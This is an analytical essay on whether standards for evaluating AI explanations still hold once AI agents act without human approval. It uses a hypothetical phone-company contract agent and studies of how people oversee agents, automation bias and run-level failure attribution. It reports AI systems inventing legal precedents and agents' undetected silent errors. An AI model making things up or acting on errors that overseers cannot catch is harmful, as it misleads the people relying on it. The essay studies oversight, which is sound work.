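# Do standards for evaluating AI explanations still hold when AI agents work without human oversight?

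## What the standards for explanations ask, and what unattended operation changes

An explanation of an AI system is an account of why the system produced an output or took an action. It may be a list of the inputs that most affected a decision, a map of the parts of a neural network that produced the output, or a report that someone compiles from the system's logs. An interpretation method is a procedure for producing such explanations. Researchers have written several standards for judging these methods, mostly assuming that a person will study the explanation and then make or approve a decision. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan, use software tools and act over many steps, can now do the same work without that person. It is unclear how much meeting one of these standards still matters when they do.

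Suppose a phone company runs an AI agent that changes customers' contracts. A customer writes that her bill is too high. The agent looks up her account, finds that she has used about a tenth of her data allowance for six months, picks a cheaper plan and drafts the change. It attaches an explanation listing the facts about the account that weighed most in the choice. A clerk reads the explanation and approves or rejects the change. Before launch, the company tested the explanations on its clerks, and those who saw them approved fewer bad changes than those who did not. A year later, the company drops the approval step. The model, tools and explanations stay the same, but the explanations now go to a log file or to another AI agent that checks the changes. Can the company still learn anything from the old test result?

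The case is hypothetical, but parts of it already exist. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for customer-service agents, includes a policy for a telecom agent that handles plan options, overdue bills and line suspensions, and must hand over to a human only when a request falls outside its powers. According to iTnews' *TPG Telecom wants customer-triggered AI agents*, agents at the Australian operator TPG Telecom now gather information for call-centre staff, who pass it on to customers. The company next wants customers to trigger the agents themselves instead of calling. Ofcom, the British regulator, reports in *Consumers using AI to help manage their telecoms services* that telecoms companies generally restrict what their AI applications may do, though it expects that personal agents could one day move people to better deals. In TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing*, the operators' problem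 is how much autonomy they can give an agent if they cannot show what it did, why it did it, and whether it stayed within its limits.

### Degrees of human involvement

"Without a person" can describe quite different arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and they sort agents by the role that remains for the user:

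- At level 1 the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over at any time.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plans and can pause it but cannot take control.
- At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for a consequential action.
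- At level 5 the user is an observer, with logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

The phone company's clerk is an approver, because changing a contract is a consequential action. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. Some of the other scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares tie autonomy to capability, so an agent moves up the scale as it becomes more capable. The design view is the useful one for the phone company, because the company changed only who has to approve its agent's actions.

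The scale does not always distinguish agents that a person oversees from agents that nobody does. Feng and colleagues let the "user" be either a human or another AI, so an agent whose changes a second agent approves would be at level 4 with no person involved. Level 5 covers both an agent whose logs a supervisor follows all day and one whose logs nobody opens. For explanations, it matters whether a person approves each step, watches and can intervene, or does neither while the agent works. An unattended agent is one that plans, uses tools and acts without a person reviewing each step. An agent with a supervisor at a dashboard is still unattended by this definition, but the supervisor could act on an explanation in time.

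Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run with given tools in a given environment. An agent certified for level 4 would need a new certificate to run at level 5. It seems reasonable to be just as cautious about evidence on the agent's explanations, and not to assume that what was found at level 4 holds at level 5.

Dropping the approval step also means there is more to explain. The clerk judged one drafted change, while the unattended agent completes a run, which is the whole sequence of its states, actions and observations on one task. The research literature calls this a trajectory.

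### Faithful, plausible and relevant explanations

An explanation can be good in one way but not in another. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Relevance is whether it helps a given reader with a given task.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show how easily a test can confuse the first two qualities. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations tend to come with correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude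 that neither users' performance nor human judgements of quality should count as evidence of faithfulness. They point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

The phone company's test has this weakness. Its clerks let through fewer bad changes, so the explanations were useful to them. But explanations that misdescribe the agent could have produced the same result if they merely looked odd when the agent was wrong. A clerk might notice the oddness, but saving the explanation to a log file wouldn't catch it. The company never measured whether another agent would notice it.

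### Three earlier standards

The oldest standard relevant to this case comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms "to a human" and divides evaluation into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real experts doing the real task. For the phone company, this means clerks deciding actual contract changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim would also measure how much an explanation written by a person helps the same clerks, as a demanding baseline. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. The experimenter might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or ask what would have to change in the input for the model to decide differently. In forward simulation, people see an input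 and an explanation and must predict the model's output. This measures simulatability, which is whether a reader can predict a model's behaviour from the explanation alone. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores methods on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found that researchers in that field rarely used application-grounded evaluation because it takes a long time and is specific to one application.

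Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend the functional level mainly for kinds of model that have already passed some test with people, although it looks like the natural choice for an unattended agent because nobody has to read anything. A tester who prefers the shorter explanation assumes somebody has shown that short explanations help. If the evidence for that came from clerks, it may not apply to a machine reader, which might handle four hundred rules as well as four, or might stumble over something that no clerk would notice.

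Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe systems that need no explanation. Ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance all run without human intervention, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long study and real use have given people grounds to trust the system. Explanation becomes necessary when the designers cannot fully specify what they want from the system. Contract changes seem to need explanation, because mistakes cost customers money and "a plan that suits this customer" is hard to specify completely. Perhaps the company could eventually exempt some narrow and reversible class of changes, but the case for doing so would rest on a long record of results rather than on the explanations.

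In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) proposed three criteria, abbreviated PDR. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data. Good average accuracy isn't enough, since errors may fall mostly on one group of cases. Descriptive accuracy, which corresponds to faithfulness, is how objectively the interpretation method captures what the model has learned. Relevance is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem it cares about. A patient, a doctor and a statistician may each want a different account of the same model.

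Descriptive accuracy is hard to measure. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often rely on a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. Where possible, it is better to generate data from a process the researcher designed, train a model until it predicts that data almost perfectly, and check whether the interpretation method recovers the process. For relevance, the strongest evidence is that someone used the method to solve a real problem. Studies with crowdworkers are weaker evidence, because crowdworkers are seldom the people who will use the explanation.

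One of their examples shows how much an explanation's usefulness can depend on the reader. Researchers had trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die, so that hospitals could prioritize those at most risk. The form of the model let them inspect the effect of each factor separately, and they saw that it treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma raises the risk, but patients with asthma in the data had survived more often because their doctors had treated them aggressively. The explanation was faithful because the model had learned that pattern. It prevented harm because people who knew some medicine read it and saw that acting on the pattern would be dangerous.

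*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) covers any conclusion that people draw from data, not just explanations. It sets out three principles, known as PCS. Predictability is a check against reality, usually on data that the model has not seen. Computability means that the analysis is feasible with the time and machines available. Stability means that the conclusion would still hold if the analyst had made other reasonable choices, such as cleaning the data differently or using a different type of model.

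In their notation, an analyst considers a family of prediction functions h^(λ), one for each choice λ, and an error measure ℓ(h, x, y) that grows as the prediction h(x) gets further from the observed y. The analyst discards functions that do badly on held-out data. A conclusion is stable if it holds across all the remaining functions.

These choices can matter a great deal. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) describes a course in which graduate students cleaned the same medical dataset with guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and inconsistent entries so differently that the performance of the resulting models varied about as much as it did when the researchers randomly resampled each student's data. For generative AI, Rewolinski and Yu suggest an easy version of this check: reword the prompt, or give it to several systems,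 and see whether the answer stays much the same. The phone company could test its explanations this way, since two nearly identical requests for a cheaper plan should not produce unrelated reasons.

### The five tiers of TRUST

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, build on PDR and PCS to make a single graded standard called TRUST, after the initials of its five tiers. Later tiers require progressively stronger evidence from outside the method. Their larger aim is contestability, people's ability to understand, challenge and change a system's decisions and the values built into it.

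Tier 1, "Task-Aligned PDR Foundations", adopts the three criteria and makes them stricter. The evaluator needs several measures of predictive accuracy suited to the task, such as sensitivity and worst-case error, with separate results for important subgroups. The explanation must be faithful to the system's internal logic and understandable to its intended audience. It must also be useful to named stakeholders for a named task, a requirement Sanchez and Yu tie directly to the human workflow around the system.

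Tier 2, "Rigorous Epistemic Grounding", introduces expert review. The reviewer, or other reference, must be independent and trusted in the field. Because explanations can be persuasive but wrong, Sanchez and Yu want blinded reviews and negative controls, which are weak or random results mixed in with the real ones to test whether the expert can tell them apart. The explanations should come in a form the expert already knows. Nobody can review every case, so the sample should favour risky cases and those near the boundary between two decisions. Sanchez and Yu also allow specialised AI systems to do part of the auditing if they have been tested for safety and trustworthiness.

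Tier 3, "Unifying Semantic Understanding", is about whether everyone takes the same meaning from an explanation. Similar inputs must lead to similar explanations. Words must not change meaning between professions, as "bias" does between a statistician and a regulator. The evaluator must also document how they chose the examples and show that these represent the cases in which people will use the method.

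Tier 4, "Scope Transferability", requires a method to work outside the setting where it was developed. Sanchez and Yu ask for tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, a clear statement of where the method applies, and trials under controlled conditions where the tester knows the true answer. They observe that developers of interpretation methods have often relied on a handful of examples.

To meet Tier 5, "Targeted Prospective Validation", an explanation must suggest something specific that people can test. They must then test it, and the result must confirm it and benefit an identifiable group. For example, the phone company might notice from the explanations that the agent doesn't take foreign travel into account, correct that for a random half of customers, and count the complaints about roaming charges in each half.

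### The grades

Sanchez and Yu apply the standard to four methods. The iterative random forest (iRF) looks for combinations of factors that recur together across many decision trees. Contextual Decomposition for Transformers (CD-T) traces which internal components of a language model contribute to its output; Sanchez and Yu grade its use on a model that reads pathology reports and scores prostate cancer. The Spectral Explainer (SPEX) hides parts of a text to find which combinations of words drive a language model's answer. Generative Causal Testing (GCT) uses a model that predicts brain activity to form a hypothesis about which concepts excite a given brain region, then tests it on people in a scanner with stories written by a language model.

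| Tier | iRF | CD-T | SPEX | GCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: PDR foundations | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2: expert grounding | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 3: shared meaning | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4: transfer | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5: prospective test | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

CD-T loses marks because its output describes the flow of computation, while a urologist wants a clinical reason, and nobody has shown that urologists can reliably work out that reason from the output. SPEX loses marks because the combinations of words it finds are hard even for researchers to interpret. GCT gives readable summaries, but it loses marks because a language model writes them and may oversimplify or invent. GCT still gets "robust" on tier 5, the last tier, because its design includes an experiment on real brains.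 A high grade on the last tier therefore does not guarantee high grades on the earlier ones.

These grades are not independent assessments, because Bin Yu co-authored the work on all four methods, as well as the PDR criteria and the PCS principles from which TRUST derives. Sanchez and Yu say that the development of iRF inspired the core principles of TRUST, so iRF's top grade of tier 5 is unsurprising, although it rests partly on laboratory experiments. To their credit, they are frank about the weaknesses of the other three methods. But they set no numerical threshold between "partial" and "robust", and another evaluator could easily set it elsewhere. All four methods explain models that classify, predict or answer questions, and none of the graded cases involves an agent that takes actions.

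### The proposed extension to agents

Sanchez and Yu mention agents only in their closing discussion, where they suggest that TRUST could expand to autonomous systems of several agents. Stakeholders would then include machine orchestrators, which are agents that direct the work of other agents, and domain experts would include specialised critic agents. Evaluation would cover telemetry between agents, meaning the communication protocols they use among themselves, as well as the interpretation method. In the phone company's case, the agent that checks contract changes would stand in for the expert, and the evaluator would also grade its exchanges with the contract agent.

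Sanchez and Yu acknowledge that contestability is a human-centred idea, but argue that its mechanisms (transparency, interrogation and the ability to steer) matter just as much to a machine orchestrator, which needs them to detect misalignment and to stop failures from spreading unnoticed from agent to agent. That is plausible, but they offer it as "initial thoughts" and do not test it or grade any critic agent or telemetry. They also do not explain how anyone would establish that a critic agent deserves the trust that tier 2 places in an established human expert, which is probably the hardest part of the proposal.

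Even without the extension, the existing tiers have consequences for the phone company. The stability check in tier 3 compares explanations with each other and does not depend on who reads them, so a good result there should carry over as long as customers keep sending the same kinds of request. For tier 1, however, Sanchez and Yu define relevance by stakeholder, task and workflow. The company has changed both the workflow and the reader, so its old evidence of relevance does not cover the current arrangement. In tier 4, Sanchez and Yu require a method to withstand differences in how and when practitioners use the system, among other changes. Removing the approval step is a large difference of that kind, and the company has no test that covers it.

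## Listing what the person in the loop was there to do

The phone company removed one step from its process, but the clerk at that step was doing several things. The standards also rely on people who never saw the approval screen. The company can't tell how much of its old test result still applies until it lists what all these people did and which criteria depend on someone doing it.

### Five jobs

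People did five jobs around the contract agent:

- Someone read the explanation. The clerk used it to form a view of the proposed change.
- Someone supplied the expert reference. A tariff specialist said which plan was right for a customer, so that testers had something to compare the agent with.
- Someone could stop or correct an action. The clerk could reject the change or choose another plan.
- Someone affected could contest the decision. The customer could object and ask for reasons.
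- Someone investigated afterwards. When a change went wrong, a complaints handler or the regulator worked out what had happened.

The clerk's jobs were reading and stopping. She also made the last two jobs easier, because a customer could ask her to reconsider and an investigator could ask her why she had approved the change.

People often act on an explanation after reading it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. They showed each one a mock screen from an AI system that recommended drug doses to doctors or course placements to teachers, and asked what they would do with it. The participants described 60 different actions, which relied on 12 categories of information. Some actions took place inside the system, such as opening a patient's record, and others outside it, such as calling a pharmacist or talking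 to a caregiver. Some were only changes of belief. One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing which variables the model had used, could think of nothing except trusting it more. The study is small, and it records what professionals say they would do. But a clerk who reads an explanation might well phone a customer to ask whether she is about to travel, and nobody makes that call when the explanation goes straight to a log file.

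### Where the standards rely on people

The table shows which of the phone company's staff and customers fill each of the five jobs for each criterion. PDR and PCS have no rows of their own because TRUST includes their criteria. A dash means the criterion needs nobody in that job. Sanchez and Yu name some of these roles, while other entries are inferences from what a criterion requires.

| Criterion | Reading | Expert reference | Stopping or correcting | Contesting | Investigating |
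|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the real task (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Clerk decides with the explanation | Specialist writes a rival explanation | Clerk rejects bad changes | – | – |
| Predictive accuracy | – | Specialist says which plan was right | – | – | – |
| Faithfulness | Clerk must understand the explanation | – | – | – | – |
| Relevance | Clerk must find it useful | – | Clerk uses it to reject bad changes | Customer uses it to challenge a change | – |
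| Expert validation | – | Specialist reviews explanations blind | – | – | – |
| Audit of a sample | – | Specialist checks risky and borderline changes | – | – | Specialist looks for recurring faults |
| Stability | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shared language | Clerk and engineer take the same meaning | – | – | – | Regulator takes that meaning too |
| Representative examples | – | Specialist says which customer groups matter | – | – | – |
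| Transfer | – | – | – | – | – |
| Prospective test | Engineer finds something to test | – | Engineer corrects the agent | – | – |

If the company drops the approval step, the clerk no longer does the jobs in the reading and stopping columns. The specialist's column doesn't change as long as the company keeps paying the specialist to review samples. Stability and transfer don't require a person in any of the five jobs, though the company would still have to run the transfer tests with the agent working unattended.

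The columns for contesting and investigating are nearly empty. Contestability is the larger aim of TRUST, but relevance is the main criterion that supports it. Sanchez and Yu consider an explanation irrelevant for this purpose if it omits the value choices behind a decision, because the people affected then can't challenge those choices. They also want TRUST to cover live monitoring and audits after a failure, but no tier tests whether an investigator could work out what went wrong.

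None of the standards requires that anyone be able to stop the system. There was little reason to require this while a clerk approved every change. Without her, the company could in principle score well on most of these criteria even if nobody were able to block a bad change.

### Whether explanations improved people's decisions

Sanchez and Yu know that people can be poor readers. They open with cases of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation, in which clinicians overrode their own correct judgement and lawyers filed precedents that an AI system had made up. They ask for blinding and negative controls to protect the expert reviewer from this bias, but ask for no such protection for the everyday reader, whose decisions supply the evidence of relevance.

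*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) treats as an open problem how to measure whether an explanation improves a human decision, and calls for studies of people working under realistic time pressure. Experiments so far have mostly used simpler tasks, but three from 2026 give similar results.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant used short profiles to judge 20 cases, deciding either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation by the language model GPT-4o in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was correct about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and style.

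Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI more often when its advice came with an explanation, and the increase was statistically significant for the neutral style. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had predicted, before collecting the data, that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, but the experiment did not support this prediction.

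In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations helped overall. Participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without one and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations made people more willing to follow an adviser, which improves results when the adviser is usually right.

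*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence still went up.

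These results make the phone company's test look unusual. Its clerks approved fewer bad changes when they had explanations, which means they overrode wrong advice more often. None of these experiments found that effect. Trained clerks working on familiar tariffs may be better at overriding wrong advice than volunteers guessing a stranger's income. But the company should check whether its clerks also rejected more good changes. If they did, the explanations may only have made them warier of the agent.

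### How people supervise agents

An agent's work is harder to review than a single prediction because the mistake may be at any step of a run. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of people supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The interface listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical faults. On an easier task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

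Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. They found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that plausible explanations can mislead people even when they can see the agent's steps.

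People are much more likely to notice a mistake when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a defect that made a check fail, or had a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily found the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. In earlier interviews with twelve regular AI users, one said they seldom looked closely at an agent's work until something failed. A wrong contract change is usually a silent defect, because the billing system accepts it and the customer finds out weeks later.

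Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in ordinary use. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. The Decoder interprets the same numbers as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still leave about nine turns in ten uninterrupted.

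In agents that companies other than Anthropic built on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. So people seem to be least involved in the runs that are hardest to check.

Six months later, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. It explains why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of requests for permission to take a single action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly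 dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. They also saw the text of a command rather than an explanation of the agent's reasons, so the experiment measures how often people stop an agent more than how well they read its explanations. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison within the experiment, and one would expect such a fall among people who have already approved fifty requests.

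### The case that little is lost

If people catch so few errors, removing those people may do less harm than the standards imply. Anthropic's decision rests on roughly this argument. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six that the check let through. Other results also support the argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people scored about 49% with help from an AI they had been told was right about 76% of the time. If the AI was that accurate on those questions, they would have scored much higher by copying it. Marusich and colleagues found that only 30% of the people who saw a prediction without an explanation beat the AI's accuracy.

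If explanations helped mainly by making people agree with a system that was usually right, the company's good result on relevance was weak evidence about the explanations even while the clerks were there.

However, Anthropic replaced the person with another check. A company that sends the explanations to a log file has no other check, so it loses whatever share of the errors the person used to catch. The commands in the experiment were also visibly dangerous, so any person or program that read them could have seen the problem. But nobody can tell from reading a switch to a cheaper plan that it is wrong for a customer who is moving abroad next month. These results cover only one of the five jobs, and only the kind of error that takes the least knowledge of the situation to catch.

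### Context and responsibility

People may be worth keeping in the loop for what they know, even if they are bad at spotting errors. The best evidence is in the same two publications from Anthropic. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. Users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action, but 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic doesn't report why, but a person can compare a plan with what they want, which they often can't do with a single command.

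Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw something similar. Participants' idea of a correct result was partly subjective and changed as the agent worked, so no test written beforehand could have captured it. They expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

At the phone company, the customer often has relevant knowledge that the clerk lacks. The clerk learns about her move abroad only by asking, and the agent could ask her directly and wait for her to confirm the plan. Claude Code already stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more often on harder tasks, though Anthropic concedes that it may not pick the right moments. So the company could drop the approval step and still keep much of the context, provided that a person answers the agent's questions.

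Responsibility is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured it. Making a clerk responsible for changes she can't effectively check gives the customer somebody to blame but little protection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". Somebody still needs the authority to reverse a change and the duty to answer for it. The company has to appoint that person, but they don't need to have approved the change beforehand.

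*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a stronger claim for supervision, concluding that people must judge an agent's actions as it runs. It argues that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, that thorough testing of long runs costs more than most companies can afford, and that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors. These premises seem right, but the conclusion depends on people being able to judge the actions. Participants in the studies by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could not do so reliably, even with only one short task or a handful of them.

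### The case for waiting

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they pursue full autonomy. Agents make things up, misread vague instructions and have no legal responsibility for what they do. A person can correct them, clarify the goal and answer for the result. Zou and colleagues express the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness U of a system:

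U = V·S − C_h − C_e

V is the value of a successful task, S the share of tasks that succeed, C_h the cost of people's time, and C_e the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement, h*, maximizes U. More involvement should raise S and lower C_e, but it also raises C_h. Zou and colleagues believe h* is well above zero for complex work today.

They anticipate the objection that people are unreliable. They reply that even imperfect feedback often contains knowledge the model lacks, and that an agent without feedback may repeat its own biases, with much worse consequences. The figures on interruptions and rejected plans fit this reply fairly well. The reply gives less support to the kind of involvement the phone company had, in which a clerk approved every change.

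A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 changes, of which 50 are bad, and a clerk spends two minutes on each. If she catches errors at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, she spends 33 hours stopping about seven bad changes, or nearly five hours for each. Suppose instead that the company sends her only the 100 riskiest changes, which contain half of the bad ones, and she catches 17% of those because she is fresher. She then stops about four in a little over three hours. The catch rates come from a different kind of work, and the other numbers are invented. But if attention fades with repetition, h* can easily be a small amount of well-targeted review, and more review would lower U.

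Many deployed agents still work under close human control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A company therefore can't use an agent's accuracy alone to decide how much human review the agent needs.

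Zou and colleagues accept that h* will fall as agents improve. Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code suggests that it has been falling for programming. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3. This makes the advice to wait hard to follow, because Zou and colleagues don't say what measurement would show that the wait is over for a particular task. The phone company could get part of the answer by planting known bad changes among those its clerks approve and counting how many they catch, but only while clerks still approve changes.

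## Explaining a whole run instead of a single output

A clerk judging one drafted change may need only a list of the facts that most influenced the choice of plan. That list is less useful to someone investigating an unattended agent, because the mistake may have happened before the agent chose a plan.

Suppose a customer has two lines on her account, one for herself and one for her son. The agent looks up the son's line by mistake, sees that it uses a tenth of its data allowance, and moves the customer's own line to a plan with far too little data. The explanation lists low data use as the main reason. This is faithful, since low data use did lead to the choice, but the error was in the lookup. Researchers call this type of explanation an attribution. It scores the inputs to one output by how much each affected it. A complaints handler would ask which step went wrong and why the agent took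 that action at that point.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for explaining agents, sorts users' questions into three kinds: why they got this result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. An attribution for the agent's final choice answers only part of the first question.

### What a run consists of

A model that makes a single prediction computes y = f(x), and an attribution divides the credit for y among the parts of x. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, define an agent's run as a sequence instead:

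τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes, and o_t is what it observes as a result. In the example, s₀ contains the customer's request, a₀ is the lookup and o₀ is the son's data use. From s₁ onwards the agent's state contains a false belief. Every later action may be sensible given that belief, and success or failure is a property of the whole sequence.

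An attribution can still help explain one step of a run, but Chaduvula and colleagues say that it must come with the actions the agent could have taken instead, the state it was in when it chose, and some way to connect the explanations of separate steps. For the contract change, that would mean showing which line the usage figure came from, and that the agent could have asked the customer which line she meant. An investigator can read the agent's actions and observations in a log, but only the parts of its state that the agent wrote down.

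### An experiment with both kinds of explanation

Chaduvula and colleagues first tested attributions on a task where they should work well. They trained two classifiers to decide whether a job advert was for an IT post, used the common attribution methods SHAP and LIME to rank the words that influenced the decisions, and checked how similar the rankings stayed when the data changed slightly. Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86 for a simple model based on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The paper's abstract includes only the higher figure, although agents run on neural networks.

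They then collected 50 runs of an agent on airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and 33 runs on tasks that involve finding information on the web. An AI judge, GPT-5, received the record of each run but not its outcome, and marked which of six rubrics the run violated. A run violates the state-tracking rubric when the agent's understanding of the situation stops matching the facts, for example when it mistakes a son's data use for his mother's.

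Write f = 1 when the judge finds a violation of a given rubric, and y = 1 when the run succeeds. Two ratios then describe how the violation relates to failure:

prevalence ratio = P(f = 1 | y = 0) / P(f = 1 | y = 1)

success ratio = P(y = 1 | f = 1) / P(y = 1 | f = 0)

The first compares how common the violation is in failed and successful runs. The second compares the success rates of runs with and without the violation.

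On the airline tasks, the judge found state-tracking violations in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Those percentages correspond to 10 of 19 and 6 of 31, and the percentages for the other rubrics fit the same totals:

| Rubric violated | Failed runs (of 19) | Successful runs (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 12 | 13 |
| Error awareness and recovery | 13 | 21 |
| State tracking | 10 | 6 |
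| Tool correctness | 6 | 14 |
| Tool choice | 5 | 9 |
| Plan adherence | 4 | 4 |

State-tracking violations occurred in 10 of the 19 failed runs and 6 of the 31 successful ones, a prevalence ratio of about 2.7. Of the 16 runs with the violation, 6 succeeded, compared with 25 of the 34 without it, so the success rate with the violation was 0.51 times the rate without it. These are the paper's main results for agents.

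The sample is small, so the uncertainty is large. The difference between 10/19 and 6/31 is 0.333, with a standard error of

√(0.526 × 0.474 / 19 + 0.194 × 0.806 / 31) ≈ 0.135

This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 60 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.03. But state tracking is the most striking of six rubrics, and a standard correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below 0.008. The result is a good reason to examine state tracking in a larger sample, but it doesn't support much beyond that.

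The totals also disagree with the paper's own summary table, which lists 28 successes and 22 failures. If three of the 31 supposed successes were really failures and the judge's marks are otherwise right, the prevalence ratio could be anywhere between 2.1 and 5.5. For the web tasks, the same table lists 2 successes in 33 runs (6%) but an accuracy of 17.39%. The accuracy figure may include partial credit, but Chaduvula and colleagues do not explain the gap. They treat a wrong choice of tool as decisive on these tasks because it occurred in 15 failed runs and in neither success, but two successes give little basis for comparison. If those 15 runs had been picked at random from the 33, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was among them.

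The evidence linking state-tracking violations to failure is mainly correlational, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges, although the abstract sounds causal when it says that violations reduce the chance of success by 49%. A hard task could produce both the violation and the failure, for example by requiring more steps. The agents also ran on models from spring 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models.

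A third experiment was supposed to compare attributions and rubrics directly. Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six marks, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked intent alignment and state tracking highest, but it could not show where any particular run had gone wrong because the six marks contain no information about individual steps. Nobody applied an attribution method to the agent's choices or checked the judge's findings against a known error location. The claim that rubrics locate failures better is therefore plausible but untested.

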